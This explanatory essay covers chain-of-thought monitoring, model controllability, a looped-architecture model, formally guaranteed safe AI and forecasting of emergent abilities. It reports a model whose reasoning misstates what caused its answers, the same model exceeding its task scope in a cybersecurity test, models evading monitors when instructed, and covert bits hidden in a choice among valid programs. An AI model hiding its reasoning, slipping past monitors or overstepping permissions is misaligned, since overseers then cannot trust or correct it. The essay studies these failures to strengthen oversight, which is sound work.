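A chain of thought can sound reasonable and still omit what decided the answer. Testers can check this by supplying a cause themselves. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan and colleagues (2025) changed something in a model's task, for instance by adding a hint, and then asked a second model to judge whether the change had influenced the answer. They scored this monitor with a measure called g-mean²:

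g-mean² = (share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that flags 80% of the influenced answers and leaves 90% of the others unflagged scores 0.72. One that flags every answer catches all the influenced ones but scores 0, because it also flags all the others. The researchers found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only actions, and longer chains were typically easier to monitor.

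OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the test report published at the model's release, gives results from the same suite. Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths of text. Most of the difference arose because Astra wrote less. Its chains were sometimes empty and often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. In three of the test settings, the gap largely closed when Astra's chains were as long as Sol's.

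It remained in two others. One was Patient Opinion, a set of health questions on which the testers' change shifted Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave a rationale that appeared unrelated to the change. This is direct evidence that a 2026 frontier model's chain of thought can misstate the cause of an answer. Oddly, Astra's final answers to the same questions mentioned the planted change more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that saw only the answers would have done better on Astra than on Sol. But monitors with access to everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, were still less reliable on Astra than on Sol at most lengths.

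A model's chain of thought remains informative in some serious cases. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen as more likely to produce violations, Astra considered the scope of its task in its chain of thought every time, and often went beyond that scope anyway. A monitor could have read this reasoning before the violation. It's unclear how far this applies to real work, because Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated.

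### How far models can control what they write

If a model can control its chain of thought, a monitor has less reason to trust the text. Researchers measure this ability, called controllability, by giving a model a problem and an instruction about its reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or to avoid a certain word. The results looked reassuring in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking followed such instructions in 0.3% of cases when its chains were 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2 once used the word "XOR" after being told not to, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used the word four more times. Reinforcement learning also seemed to reduce controllability more than tenfold.

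By September this had changed. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, OpenAI reported these success rates:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Longer chains are harder to control, so the March figure isn't comparable with these, but the three models in the table wrote chains of similar length and can be compared with each other. Astra's controllability also rose during reinforcement learning, the opposite of the March finding. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. In one sabotage test, though, a sensitive monitor with access to both reasoning and actions caught nearly all attempts. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text.

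Controllability is only indirect evidence about monitoring. Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, raised compliance by 34 to 41 percentage points by changing how models began their reasoning and showing them examples, so some low scores may have reflected trouble getting started rather than inability. They also found that models better at adding material or changing style were often easier to monitor, while those better at leaving things out were often harder to monitor. A single average over all the instructions would hide this difference, and omissions are the most serious concern for monitoring.

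### Astra's architecture

In early September The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, in which part of the network feeds its output back into itself before the model writes the next token. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that repeats its middle two layers, so data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4. The model gets eight layers of processing from four layers of weights. In the calculation above, doubling L from 100 to 200 cuts the number of written results from nine to four, and the rest of the reasoning takes place in activations.

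OpenAI has confirmed the decline in monitorability, and its researchers acknowledged some looping. They said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of the company's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but outsiders can't inspect the design to verify this. There were also reports that OpenAI had deliberately limited the visibility of Astra's reasoning to improve its capabilities. The company had not confirmed these reports when TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) described them, and Pachocki complained of "confused reporting".

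If Pachocki's figure is right, the looping in Astra has much the same effect on monitoring as making an ordinary network somewhat deeper, and nobody objected to added depth in earlier models. Several critics accept that Astra itself may be tolerable but fear that other companies will copy the technique and use much more looping.

OpenAI presents the decline as an unwanted side effect. It is fairly confident that it put no significant direct training pressure on the chain of thought, and quite confident that architecture doesn't account for the rise in controllability. The second statement covers only the model's control over what it writes, which is a separate problem from writing less. Without written reasoning, Astra can do far more than earlier models could. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of solving a reasoning task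 this way were 8.6 times those of the next best model. If that model solved half the tasks, Astra would solve about 90%. In November, OpenAI's researchers reported that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, also found that better basic text prediction has the same effect, and that reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can raise controllability. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they grow more intelligent.

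A developer can adopt an architecture for its efficiency, see that it makes the model's reasoning harder to monitor, and release the model anyway. A requirement should therefore apply to the measured loss of monitorability, whether or not the developer intended it.

### Three requirements for readable reasoning

Developers should not train a model against its monitor. Suppose a coding agent loses reward whenever a monitor sees it mention a forbidden action in its reasoning. The agent can avoid the penalty by no longer taking forbidden actions or by no longer mentioning them. If those actions help it finish tasks, training may well teach it to stop mentioning them, and the developer would see fewer alarms either way.

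Training for monitorability in general may still be possible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes doing it without feedback from any monitor, provided the training improves even the least monitorable runs, preserves useful abilities, and doesn't make the model better at manipulating its reasoning. The paper acknowledges that no training objective can guarantee the last condition. The ban on training against the monitor isn't enough either. By OpenAI's account, the company largely respected the ban with Astra and monitorability fell anyway.

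Developers should measure monitorability at each stage, starting during training, when they can still change course. One method that takes relatively little work is to have a language model grade each chain of thought on legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Planting a known cause for an answer and checking whether the chain reveals it takes more work but is a stronger test, because a fluent argument that looks complete can still leave out what decided the answer. OpenAI already evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment, and has said that it will not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to demonstrate alignment. Outsiders could hold the company to this if it stated the limit as a score on a named test.

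For the coding agent, the developer could set up tasks in which the agent finds a password it could use to exceed its permissions, and require a monitor that reads both the agent's reasoning and its actions to catch 95% of the violations. The developer should report results separately for short and long reasoning chains, since an average could hide Astra's main weakness.

Finally, developers should have to justify any architecture that moves reasoning out of the text. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) outlines such a justification. The developer tests what the model can do without a chain of thought and argues that this is too little to cause a catastrophe. For anything more demanding, the developer argues that the model has to reason in text and that a monitor can understand the text, if necessary using another model to translate it. A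 very deep ordinary model could fail this test even if a looped model passed it. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, including Korbak and Balesni, want a stricter rule. They say companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety. Korbak and Balesni link their dismissal to this campaign. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that raising safety concerns had nothing to do with their dismissal.

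### The price in capability

Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. If those savings held for a frontier model, a developer who gave up looping would need two to ten times as much computation for the same performance. OpenAI's limited use of the technique presumably saves less. Another option is a smaller model that reasons at greater length. According to Inc. Russia, earlier OpenAI research found that such a model can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly and is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation, which becomes expensive over millions of requests.

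A company could reasonably pay a few times more per task for a coding agent with access to its production systems, since one serious violation might cost far more than a year of extra computation. A chatbot that suggests recipes doesn't need the same protection. But developers choose an architecture before they know all of a model's uses, and a company that pays the extra cost alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. For this reason, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

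Such a standard could stop companies from giving up readable reasoning just to save money. It could do much less about the decline that comes from better text prediction, which a developer can avoid only by building a less capable model. *Astra is hard to monitor* says it is very likely that within a year this monitoring will no longer be able to do what developers now use it for. Pachocki himself wants companies to agree on capability limits that they would not cross until they had, for example, a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

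## The case for demanding quantitative or formal guarantees

For systems whose failure could be catastrophic, some researchers would set a stricter condition than Pachocki's capability limits. They would require the developer to put an upper bound on the probability of that failure or prove that the system has a property that prevents it. If neither is possible, they think nobody should build the system.

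Nuclear safety and aviation already treat quantitative risk modelling as best practice, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which brought experts together to discuss risk tiers for advanced AI. The initiative recommends systematic qualitative modelling where quantitative methods fail. Supporters of strict guarantees would not allow that exception for the most dangerous systems, because the developer of an opaque model could always claim it.

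*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) compares AI development with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. By this comparison, AI development is still at the stage bridge building had reached in the 1870s. Users got around ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though testers had spent months on it.

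Adversaries strengthen the case for guarantees. A malicious developer could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when it sees a secret trigger. Cryptography could make the backdoor practically impossible to find without the trigger, so the model would pass any number of tests. Statistical bounds from testing also assume that future inputs resemble the test inputs, but an attacker looks for inputs that nobody tested. A proof covers every input that its assumptions allow, including untested ones.

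### The three parts of Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the name Guaranteed Safe AI for a family of approaches with three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof or a numerical bound, which other people can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

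The result has the form

P(violation of S | W) ≤ r

where S is the specification and W the world model. This resembles the earlier requirement P(H | C) ≤ r, but the harm now needs an exact mathematical definition, and an explicit model replaces a loose description of the conditions. A full formal proof corresponds to r = 0.

Without a world model, a verifier can only establish how inputs relate to outputs, for example that a program never prints a certain string. It can't establish whether a string of text causes harm, because that depends on what happens after the system produces it. The AI itself can remain a black box. In a common version of the design, a "gatekeeper" lets the AI's output reach the world only if the verifier approves it.

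Dalrymple and colleagues grade the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide. World models range from none, through opaque learned simulators, to causal models fully audited by human experts and models verified against the laws of physics. Specifications written in ordinary language and interpreted by a black-box AI reach only level 2 of 7, roughly where OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution would fall. On the verifier's scale of 0 to 10, nearly all current testing falls in the lower half, and only the top three levels give strong guarantees. At level 8, an automated search covers a known share of the possible cases. Level 9 gives a sound bound on the probability of failure, and at level 10 the proof is also short enough for people to read.

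### What a developer could prove about the coding agent

Suppose the coding agent can reach the network only through a small program called a gateway. The gateway forwards a call if its destination is on a list A that the user has approved.

The world model assumes very little about the agent, which may produce any call at all, in any order. It does assume that the gateway is the only route to the network and that the agent can't change the gateway or the list. The specification is

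forwarded(c) ⇒ destination(c) ∈ A, for every call c

To verify it, an engineer shows that the gateway contains only one instruction that sends anything, and that the program reaches this instruction only after finding the destination in A. A proof checker can confirm this mechanically. The proof doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it holds even if the agent has a hidden backdoor or an undiscovered ability.

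A proof about an agent's network access rests on assumptions that still need support, since a flaw in the operating system could give the agent another way to connect. Engineers can extend the proof to cover some of this underlying software. Researchers have formally verified seL4, the small core of an operating system, and it withstood red-team attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter, as Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026).

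The proven property is also weaker than the original requirement that the agent never act outside authorised systems. If the company's web server is on the list of permitted destinations, the agent can use it to fetch data from another team's database. The agent would then have reached an unauthorised system even though the gateway forwarded calls only to permitted destinations.

It is harder still to prove that the agent does no harm through permitted calls. An agent with permission to edit customer records could replace correct addresses with wrong ones, and the gateway could not distinguish these edits from legitimate corrections. Ruling them out would require a specification that defines a correct address and a world model that includes where the customers live.

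Between these extremes, a developer could prove many useful properties. The gateway could guarantee that every deletion follows a completed backup, or that no single payment exceeds £500. But an agent could still pay £5,000 by making ten payments of £500. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. The developer could add a daily limit, but someone would have to anticipate the workaround before the agent finds it.

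### The Future of Life Institute's tiers

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) turns the demand for guarantees into a legal standard. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, and its president is the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The standard assigns a system to a tier by counting how many of three characteristics are strong: autonomy (acting over many steps with little supervision), generality (handling a wide range of tasks, including ones it was not trained for) and intelligence (performing at the level of human experts).

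| Tier | Strong characteristics | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | One | Nothing | Qualitative guarantee: national authorities audit the system, with black-box and white-box red teaming |
| 2 | Two | The developer registers with its national authority | Quantitative guarantee: authorities approve an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm below a permitted level |
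| 3 | All three | The authority approves a safety and security plan | Formal guarantee: authorities certify a formal verification of security, controllability, a kill switch nobody can remove, and robustness to malicious use |

A ban applies above these tiers to any system that uses more than 10²⁷ FLOP in training or more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use, until an international agreement lifts the cap. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. A computer running at 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take about 116 days to reach the training limit.

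The institute put AlphaFold in Tier 1 because, although it predicts protein shapes better than any person, it is neither general nor autonomous. GPT-3 was also in Tier 1, since it was general but unreliable. The institute placed OpenAI's o3, then a new reasoning model, in Tier 2 because it combined generality with expert-level reasoning.

A coding agent that works for hours without supervision, takes on most kinds of software and matches human experts would belong in Tier 3. Its developer would therefore have to verify formally that it is robust to malicious use. Nobody knows how to specify that property for such an agent, so Tier 3 amounts to a ban for now. Tegmark accepts this. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) without at least quantitative safety bounds "should be illegal", as drugs without such bounds already are.

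The precedents support Tier 2 better than Tier 3. The Future of Life Institute points out that American nuclear plants need a study putting the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million, and that the FDA approves drugs only when their measured side effects are acceptable. Neither regulator asks for a mathematical proof about the whole system. A Tier 2 model may also cross easily into Tier 3 after approval, because a user can connect it to tools and let it run unsupervised.

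### Replacing the network with verified code

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed in 2023 that developers use neural networks to discover how to do a task, then deploy an ordinary program that does the same task instead of the network. An AI would write the program, either from a specification or by extracting the algorithm from a trained network, and would also write a proof that the program meets its specification.

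People wouldn't have to trust the AI or understand its proof. Finding a proof can be extremely difficult, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one mechanically. A wrong proof would fail the check whether the AI had made a mistake or was trying to deceive someone.

In the same talk, Tegmark described a small demonstration in which his group's automated tool analyzed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same thing. The researchers then proved, in a programming language called Dafny, that the algorithm adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set, a guarantee that tests of the network could not have provided.

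However, most of what people want from a language model has no exact definition, as addition does, so there is nothing to prove the new program against, as with the pedestrian detector. A program that reproduced everything a large model does might also be as hard to read as the weights. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledged that turning all of a black-box model's knowledge into code may require an AGI, which would be too late for a method meant to make AGI safe.

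Omohundro has since defended a more modest version. In a comment on Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025), he agreed that verifying transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. He would still use the opaque model but require it to supply a proof with each solution, and a gatekeeper would check the proof before the solution could affect anything. This approach is better suited to verifying the coding agent's output than the agent itself. If the agent writes a sorting routine, the developer can demand a proof that the routine sorts correctly.

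A correct solution could still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 programs all meet the specification, the model's choice among them can convey ten bits. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the solution is unique, so that the model can only give it or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few programming tasks have only one solution, so in practice a developer would have to limit the model's choices.

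### Whether control is mathematically impossible

Some theorists think that nobody can ever provide these guarantees for a sufficiently capable AI. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued in 2020 that advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. One of his arguments is a paradox about an AI that is ordered to disobey. If it obeys, it has to disobey, and if it disobeys, it has done what it was told. The paradox shows that no system can carry out every conceivable command, but no useful safety requirement is that broad; a shutdown mechanism, for example, only has to carry out one command.

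Yampolskiy's point about the burden of proof is more persuasive. Many researchers assume that the control problem has a solution, although nobody has shown that it does. Putting the burden of proof on developers would have much the same effect as demanding guarantees, since a developer who can't show that a system is controllable wouldn't be allowed to build it.

Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues gave a more precise argument in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021). A perfect containment program would have to decide, for any program and any input, whether running the program will harm people. Suppose somebody had written such a decider. Take any program P and input x, and build a new program Q that follows two instructions:

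1. Run P on x in a sealed simulation, where it can do no harm.
2. If P finishes, harm somebody.

Q causes harm exactly when P finishes, so the decider's output for Q would reveal whether P ever finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this correctly for every program P and input x, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that used the first to predict whether the second would finish, and then did the opposite. The perfect decider therefore can't exist.

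The reduction is sound, but it rules out only a single method that works for all programs. Proofs about particular programs are still possible. It is easy to prove that a program that counts down from 10 to 0 and then stops will finish. Engineers who want a guarantee can restrict themselves to programs of this kind, for example by allowing only loops with a fixed maximum number of rounds. The gateway is another such program. Its proof holds whatever the agent does, so the engineer doesn't have to predict the agent's behavior.

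The coding agent writes new programs, however, and a gatekeeper that had to judge the effects of each one would face the general problem again. It can avoid this by rejecting any program that comes without a valid proof, but it will then reject some harmless programs because nobody found a proof for them. Turing's result rules out a gatekeeper that always gives an answer and is always right, but it permits one that sometimes rejects programs unnecessarily. Those unnecessary rejections can be acceptable for a safety requirement, depending on how much useful work they block.

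### Proofs about a model of the world

Critics mainly object that a proof applies to symbols, and someone has to establish that the symbols match the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally checked the design of a computer that helped the Perseverance rover land on Mars. They could rule out certain design errors, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely, or even that a transistor wouldn't fail during the descent.

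Safety is harder to prove when the harm depends on how a human body or a society responds. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine never makes anything dangerous would require knowing what any sequence might do inside a person. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Defining which chatbot answers will mislead people is no easier, since a true sentence can mislead when repeated out of context.

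Proponents reply that a world model must be correct but need not be complete. A model that only puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the exact temperature. A model can similarly allow for everything a person might do, with the specification required to hold in every case. For viruses, Ammann would check whether any of a virus's proteins can interact with the proteins on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in, rather than simulate a whole body. The check would also reject some helpful gene therapies. Omohundro would use a simpler method, a proof that the machine makes only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board.

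Both proposals make the problem more tractable by changing what the developer proves, but a virus that can't enter human cells might still destroy a staple crop. The approved list, like the coding agent's list of destinations, moves the hard judgement to the board that writes it. This can be very useful because a board can deliberate without an AI attacking its software, but the guarantee then depends on how well the board judges.

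Errors in the world model also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the system provably meets its specification within the model for n steps, then the probability that it does so in reality is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, the bound is 99% for 10,000 steps but only about 37% for a million. ε has to come from observing the world, so the guarantee depends partly on the kind of evidence its supporters wanted to improve on.

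Ammann suggests several ways to limit the damage. A monitor can compare observations with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious backup system when they diverge. The developer can also verify only a short period at a time, and prove that the system always stays in a state from which the backup can recover. For the coding agent, this could mean working on a copy of the database that engineers can restore. Monitoring is sensible because the guarantee depends on the world model, which may be wrong. A critic who attended the workshop where the framework took shape went too far in replying that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. But regulators and customers should understand that the guarantee is conditional.

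Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that the world is predictable enough to model. But a verifier has to cover every plan that might work, while an attacker needs only one and can adjust it along the way. Their better reply is that all safety methods rely on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least lets auditors see and question them.

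The two sides disagree less about feasibility than their titles suggest. Ammann recommends the approach for areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because ordinary language is too open to specify. The critic from the workshop complained that advocates discuss these closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and general AI when asked why it matters. That complaint fairly describes the problem with applying the approach to frontier models, which developers sell mainly for open-ended work.

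### How large a network a verifier can handle

Researchers can also try to prove properties of a network directly. A simple method computes a range for each neuron's output, layer by layer. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, two neurons each pass it along unchanged, and a third neuron subtracts one output from the other. The result is always 0. But because the method tracks each range separately, it uses only the fact that both outputs lie between 0 and 1, and it calculates that their difference lies between −1 and 1. This range is correct but too loose to prove that the difference stays below 0.5, and the looseness tends to grow with every layer.

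More exact methods track how the numbers relate, which takes more computation. A verifier could also check every combination of active and inactive neurons, but even 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ combinations, so practical tools rule out most of them early.

*Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, an unsigned and undated summary, says verifiers have handled up to about a million neurons in specialised cases. Even if that rough figure is right, the verified properties are narrow. One example is local robustness, which means that an image classifier keeps its answer when no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. A language model is harder to verify than its neuron count suggests, because transformers also multiply activations by one another. A faster verifier would also not help a developer who has no formal definition of "authorised" for it to check.

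### ARIA's change of plan

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, the British government's agency for high-risk research. Dalrymple, the programme's first director, set out in 2024 to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

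ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* announced in November 2025 that the programme would stop investing in specialised AI systems to use its tools, because general frontier models were improving faster than expected. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning into the tools themselves. By May 2026 Ammann had become director, and she wrote in the revised programme thesis that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become "less likely". The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* reports that Dalrymple has turned to an approach to alignment based on moral realism.

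The programme now focuses on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it is funding teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI to attempt proofs that would otherwise take too much labour. A separate red team will attack each finished system. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the proving, people will need to focus on checking the specifications and assumptions, because an error there could result in a valid proof of the wrong property. The programme is due to end in late 2027. If it succeeds, a developer could buy a verified gateway for a coding agent for far less than today, but the agent itself would still be unverified.

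## Whether new capabilities can be predicted before a model is trained

Verified gateways are most valuable when nobody knows what the agent behind them will be able to do. A developer who could forecast a model's abilities before training it could set many safety requirements in advance, including how secure the training cluster has to be and which tools the finished model may use. Without forecasts, developers can add safeguards once an evaluation finds a new ability, as under some safety frameworks, or set requirements that hold whatever the model can do, like the coding agent's list of permitted destinations. Waiting for an evaluation is risky because a model may use a new ability during training, before anyone has tested for it. Covering every possible ability restricts many models that would have been harmless. Much of the disagreement between people who rely on tests and people who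 want limits or guarantees from the start is about how much warning developers will get.

Developers can already forecast the training loss well. It falls smoothly as they add computation, roughly as

L ≈ a · C^(−b)

where C is the training computation and a and b are constants that developers fit to small models. If b is 0.05, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%. Such curves have held over more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The dispute is over whether abilities are as predictable as the loss.

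### Abilities that appeared with scale

Wei and colleagues plotted published test scores from five families of language models against the computation used to train each model. On eight tasks, scores stayed close to chance over a wide range of sizes and then rose well above it. GPT-3 could hardly do three-digit addition until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, in a version with 13 billion weights. LaMDA, a Google model, needed about 10²³ FLOP. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² FLOP did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, counts 137 emergent abilities in the appendix to Wei and colleagues' paper.

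Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. For example, even the largest GPT-3 model scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause, and recommended trying a different design. Google's PaLM, trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later scored above chance without that redesign.

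A model's size does not reliably predict its capabilities. On 14 tasks from the large test collection BIG-Bench, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights scored above chance, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. The PaLM model had also used less training computation. Wei and colleagues suggest that better data and differences in architecture may explain this. A developer with better data could therefore reach a dangerous ability while staying below a legal cap on training computation like the Future of Life Institute's.

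### All-or-nothing scores

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the sharp jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right independently with probability p, and the test gives credit only when all ten are right. The expected score is then p¹⁰.

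| Accuracy per token | Score on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% |

A developer would see steady progress when measuring single tokens, but almost none and then a leap when counting only complete answers. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers gave partial credit for addition problems, larger models got progressively more digits right and the jump disappeared. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

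Wei and colleagues anticipated part of this argument. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers improved even in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought the explanation was incomplete, because scores also jumped on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right, and because they could not use the smoother loss figures to predict the model size at which a score would rise sharply.

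As the metric argument suggests, developers can usefully measure progress on the separate steps of a task. For safety, however, the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, because an attack that gets nine steps out of ten right still fails. The danger can therefore rise steeply while the underlying skill improves gradually. If an agent makes twenty independent attempts at a ten-step break-in and gets each step right half the time, it has about a 2% chance of succeeding at least once. At 80% per step, the chance is about 90%.

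A developer can forecast a rise in a harmful capability only if it knows which steps the harm requires and how often the model fails at each. This is feasible for familiar tasks. For example, if Anthropic had scored Opus 4.6's partial progress in attacking Firefox, it might have had some warning of Mythos Preview's large improvement. But a developer can't score the steps of an attack it hasn't anticipated, such as talking a help desk into resetting a password.

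### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested the metric argument on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They scored the checkpoints on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score:

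Brier score = (1/N) · Σᵢ Σⱼ (yᵢⱼ − ŷᵢⱼ)²

Here N is the number of questions, ŷᵢⱼ is the probability the model gives to option j of question i, and yᵢⱼ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A model that gives equal probability to four options scores 0.75. If it raises the correct option to 30% but gives one wrong option 35% and splits the rest evenly, its Brier score improves to about 0.67, but its top answer is still wrong, so its accuracy on that question is zero.

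All three measures began to improve markedly only after the training loss had fallen below a certain value. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that appears only in models with lower loss. This helps with forecasting because developers can predict the loss. Once one model has shown the loss at which an ability begins, another developer can estimate when its own model will reach that loss, provided the data are comparable. The first developer to reach it cannot forecast the ability this way because there is no earlier model to use as a reference.

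*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports jumps on several continuous measures at once, including word length and vocabulary, and attributes them to a real reorganisation of the model. The models were small, so this does not show that large ones reorganise in the same way. But these results and those from Du and colleagues make it hard to argue that every jump comes from the scoring.

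### The part played by chance

Two models of the same design can acquire an ability at different times, or only one may acquire it, because they started from different seeds. A seed is a number that sets a model's random starting weights. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, of Pythia, an open family of language models. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random during training, when a model learned the attention pattern that the task required. Attention is the mechanism a transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens.

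The same paper describes a related result by Zhao and colleagues, who found that on many tasks, models of one size either solved the task reliably or failed entirely, depending on the random seed. The share that solved it grew with size. Suppose two seeds in ten succeed at a small size and eight in ten at a larger one. The average success rate rises from 20% to 80%, which looks gradual even though each model either has the ability or lacks it. A developer who trained three small models would find the ability in none of them about half the time, since 0.8³ ≈ 0.51.

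Frontier training runs cost too much to repeat ten times, so the developer sees only one of the possible outcomes. The best available forecast may therefore be a probability, and a requirement based on it should set the probability above which extra safeguards apply. But the Pythia models are tiny by current standards. If success becomes nearly certain as models grow, chance will matter mainly for abilities that are just coming within a frontier model's reach, which developers most want to forecast.

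### Forecasts from smaller or unfinished models

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell and colleagues tried to predict from small models when an ability would appear in larger ones. They fine-tuned the small models, which means they trained them further, in this case on examples of a single task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models than would otherwise have it, and with more examples it appeared in even weaker ones. They fitted a curve to this shift and extrapolated it to estimate when the ability would appear without fine-tuning. Using only small models, they could predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

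A fourfold lead in computation is useful but modest. PaLM used about five times the computation of the largest models that had failed the Word in Context test, which is more than a fourfold lead would cover. To use the method, a developer also needs a specific task and training examples for it.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters and found that they learned skills in much the same order, even across families trained on different data. The researchers could also predict how models would progress on some composite tasks without testing them on those tasks. They did this by measuring the similarity between function vectors, which are internal patterns that represent a task. Developers could use the usual order as a schedule and pause training if a model learned a skill earlier than expected, but this would work only for skills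 already on the schedule.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) set a stricter standard by recording every prediction before the data for it existed. In one experiment, Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings but different random seeds, and forecast when each would learn induction, the ability to continue a repeated pattern. For example, if "Marta Lindqvist" has appeared once in a text, a model with this ability will predict "Lindqvist" the next time "Marta" appears. Before models learn induction, they form a previous-token head, a component that lets them use information about the token just before the current one.

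The 30 models formed this part in almost exactly the same order as they learned induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 is a perfect match). The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models just as well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe then tried to make the method fail. In an artificial language where information about the previous token was useful for other reasons, the simple rule gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the models could not acquire the ability. A rule that combined several signs of the underlying mechanism gave no false alarms. The simple rule's failure matters for developers because a sign that works well in one setting may be worthless in another.

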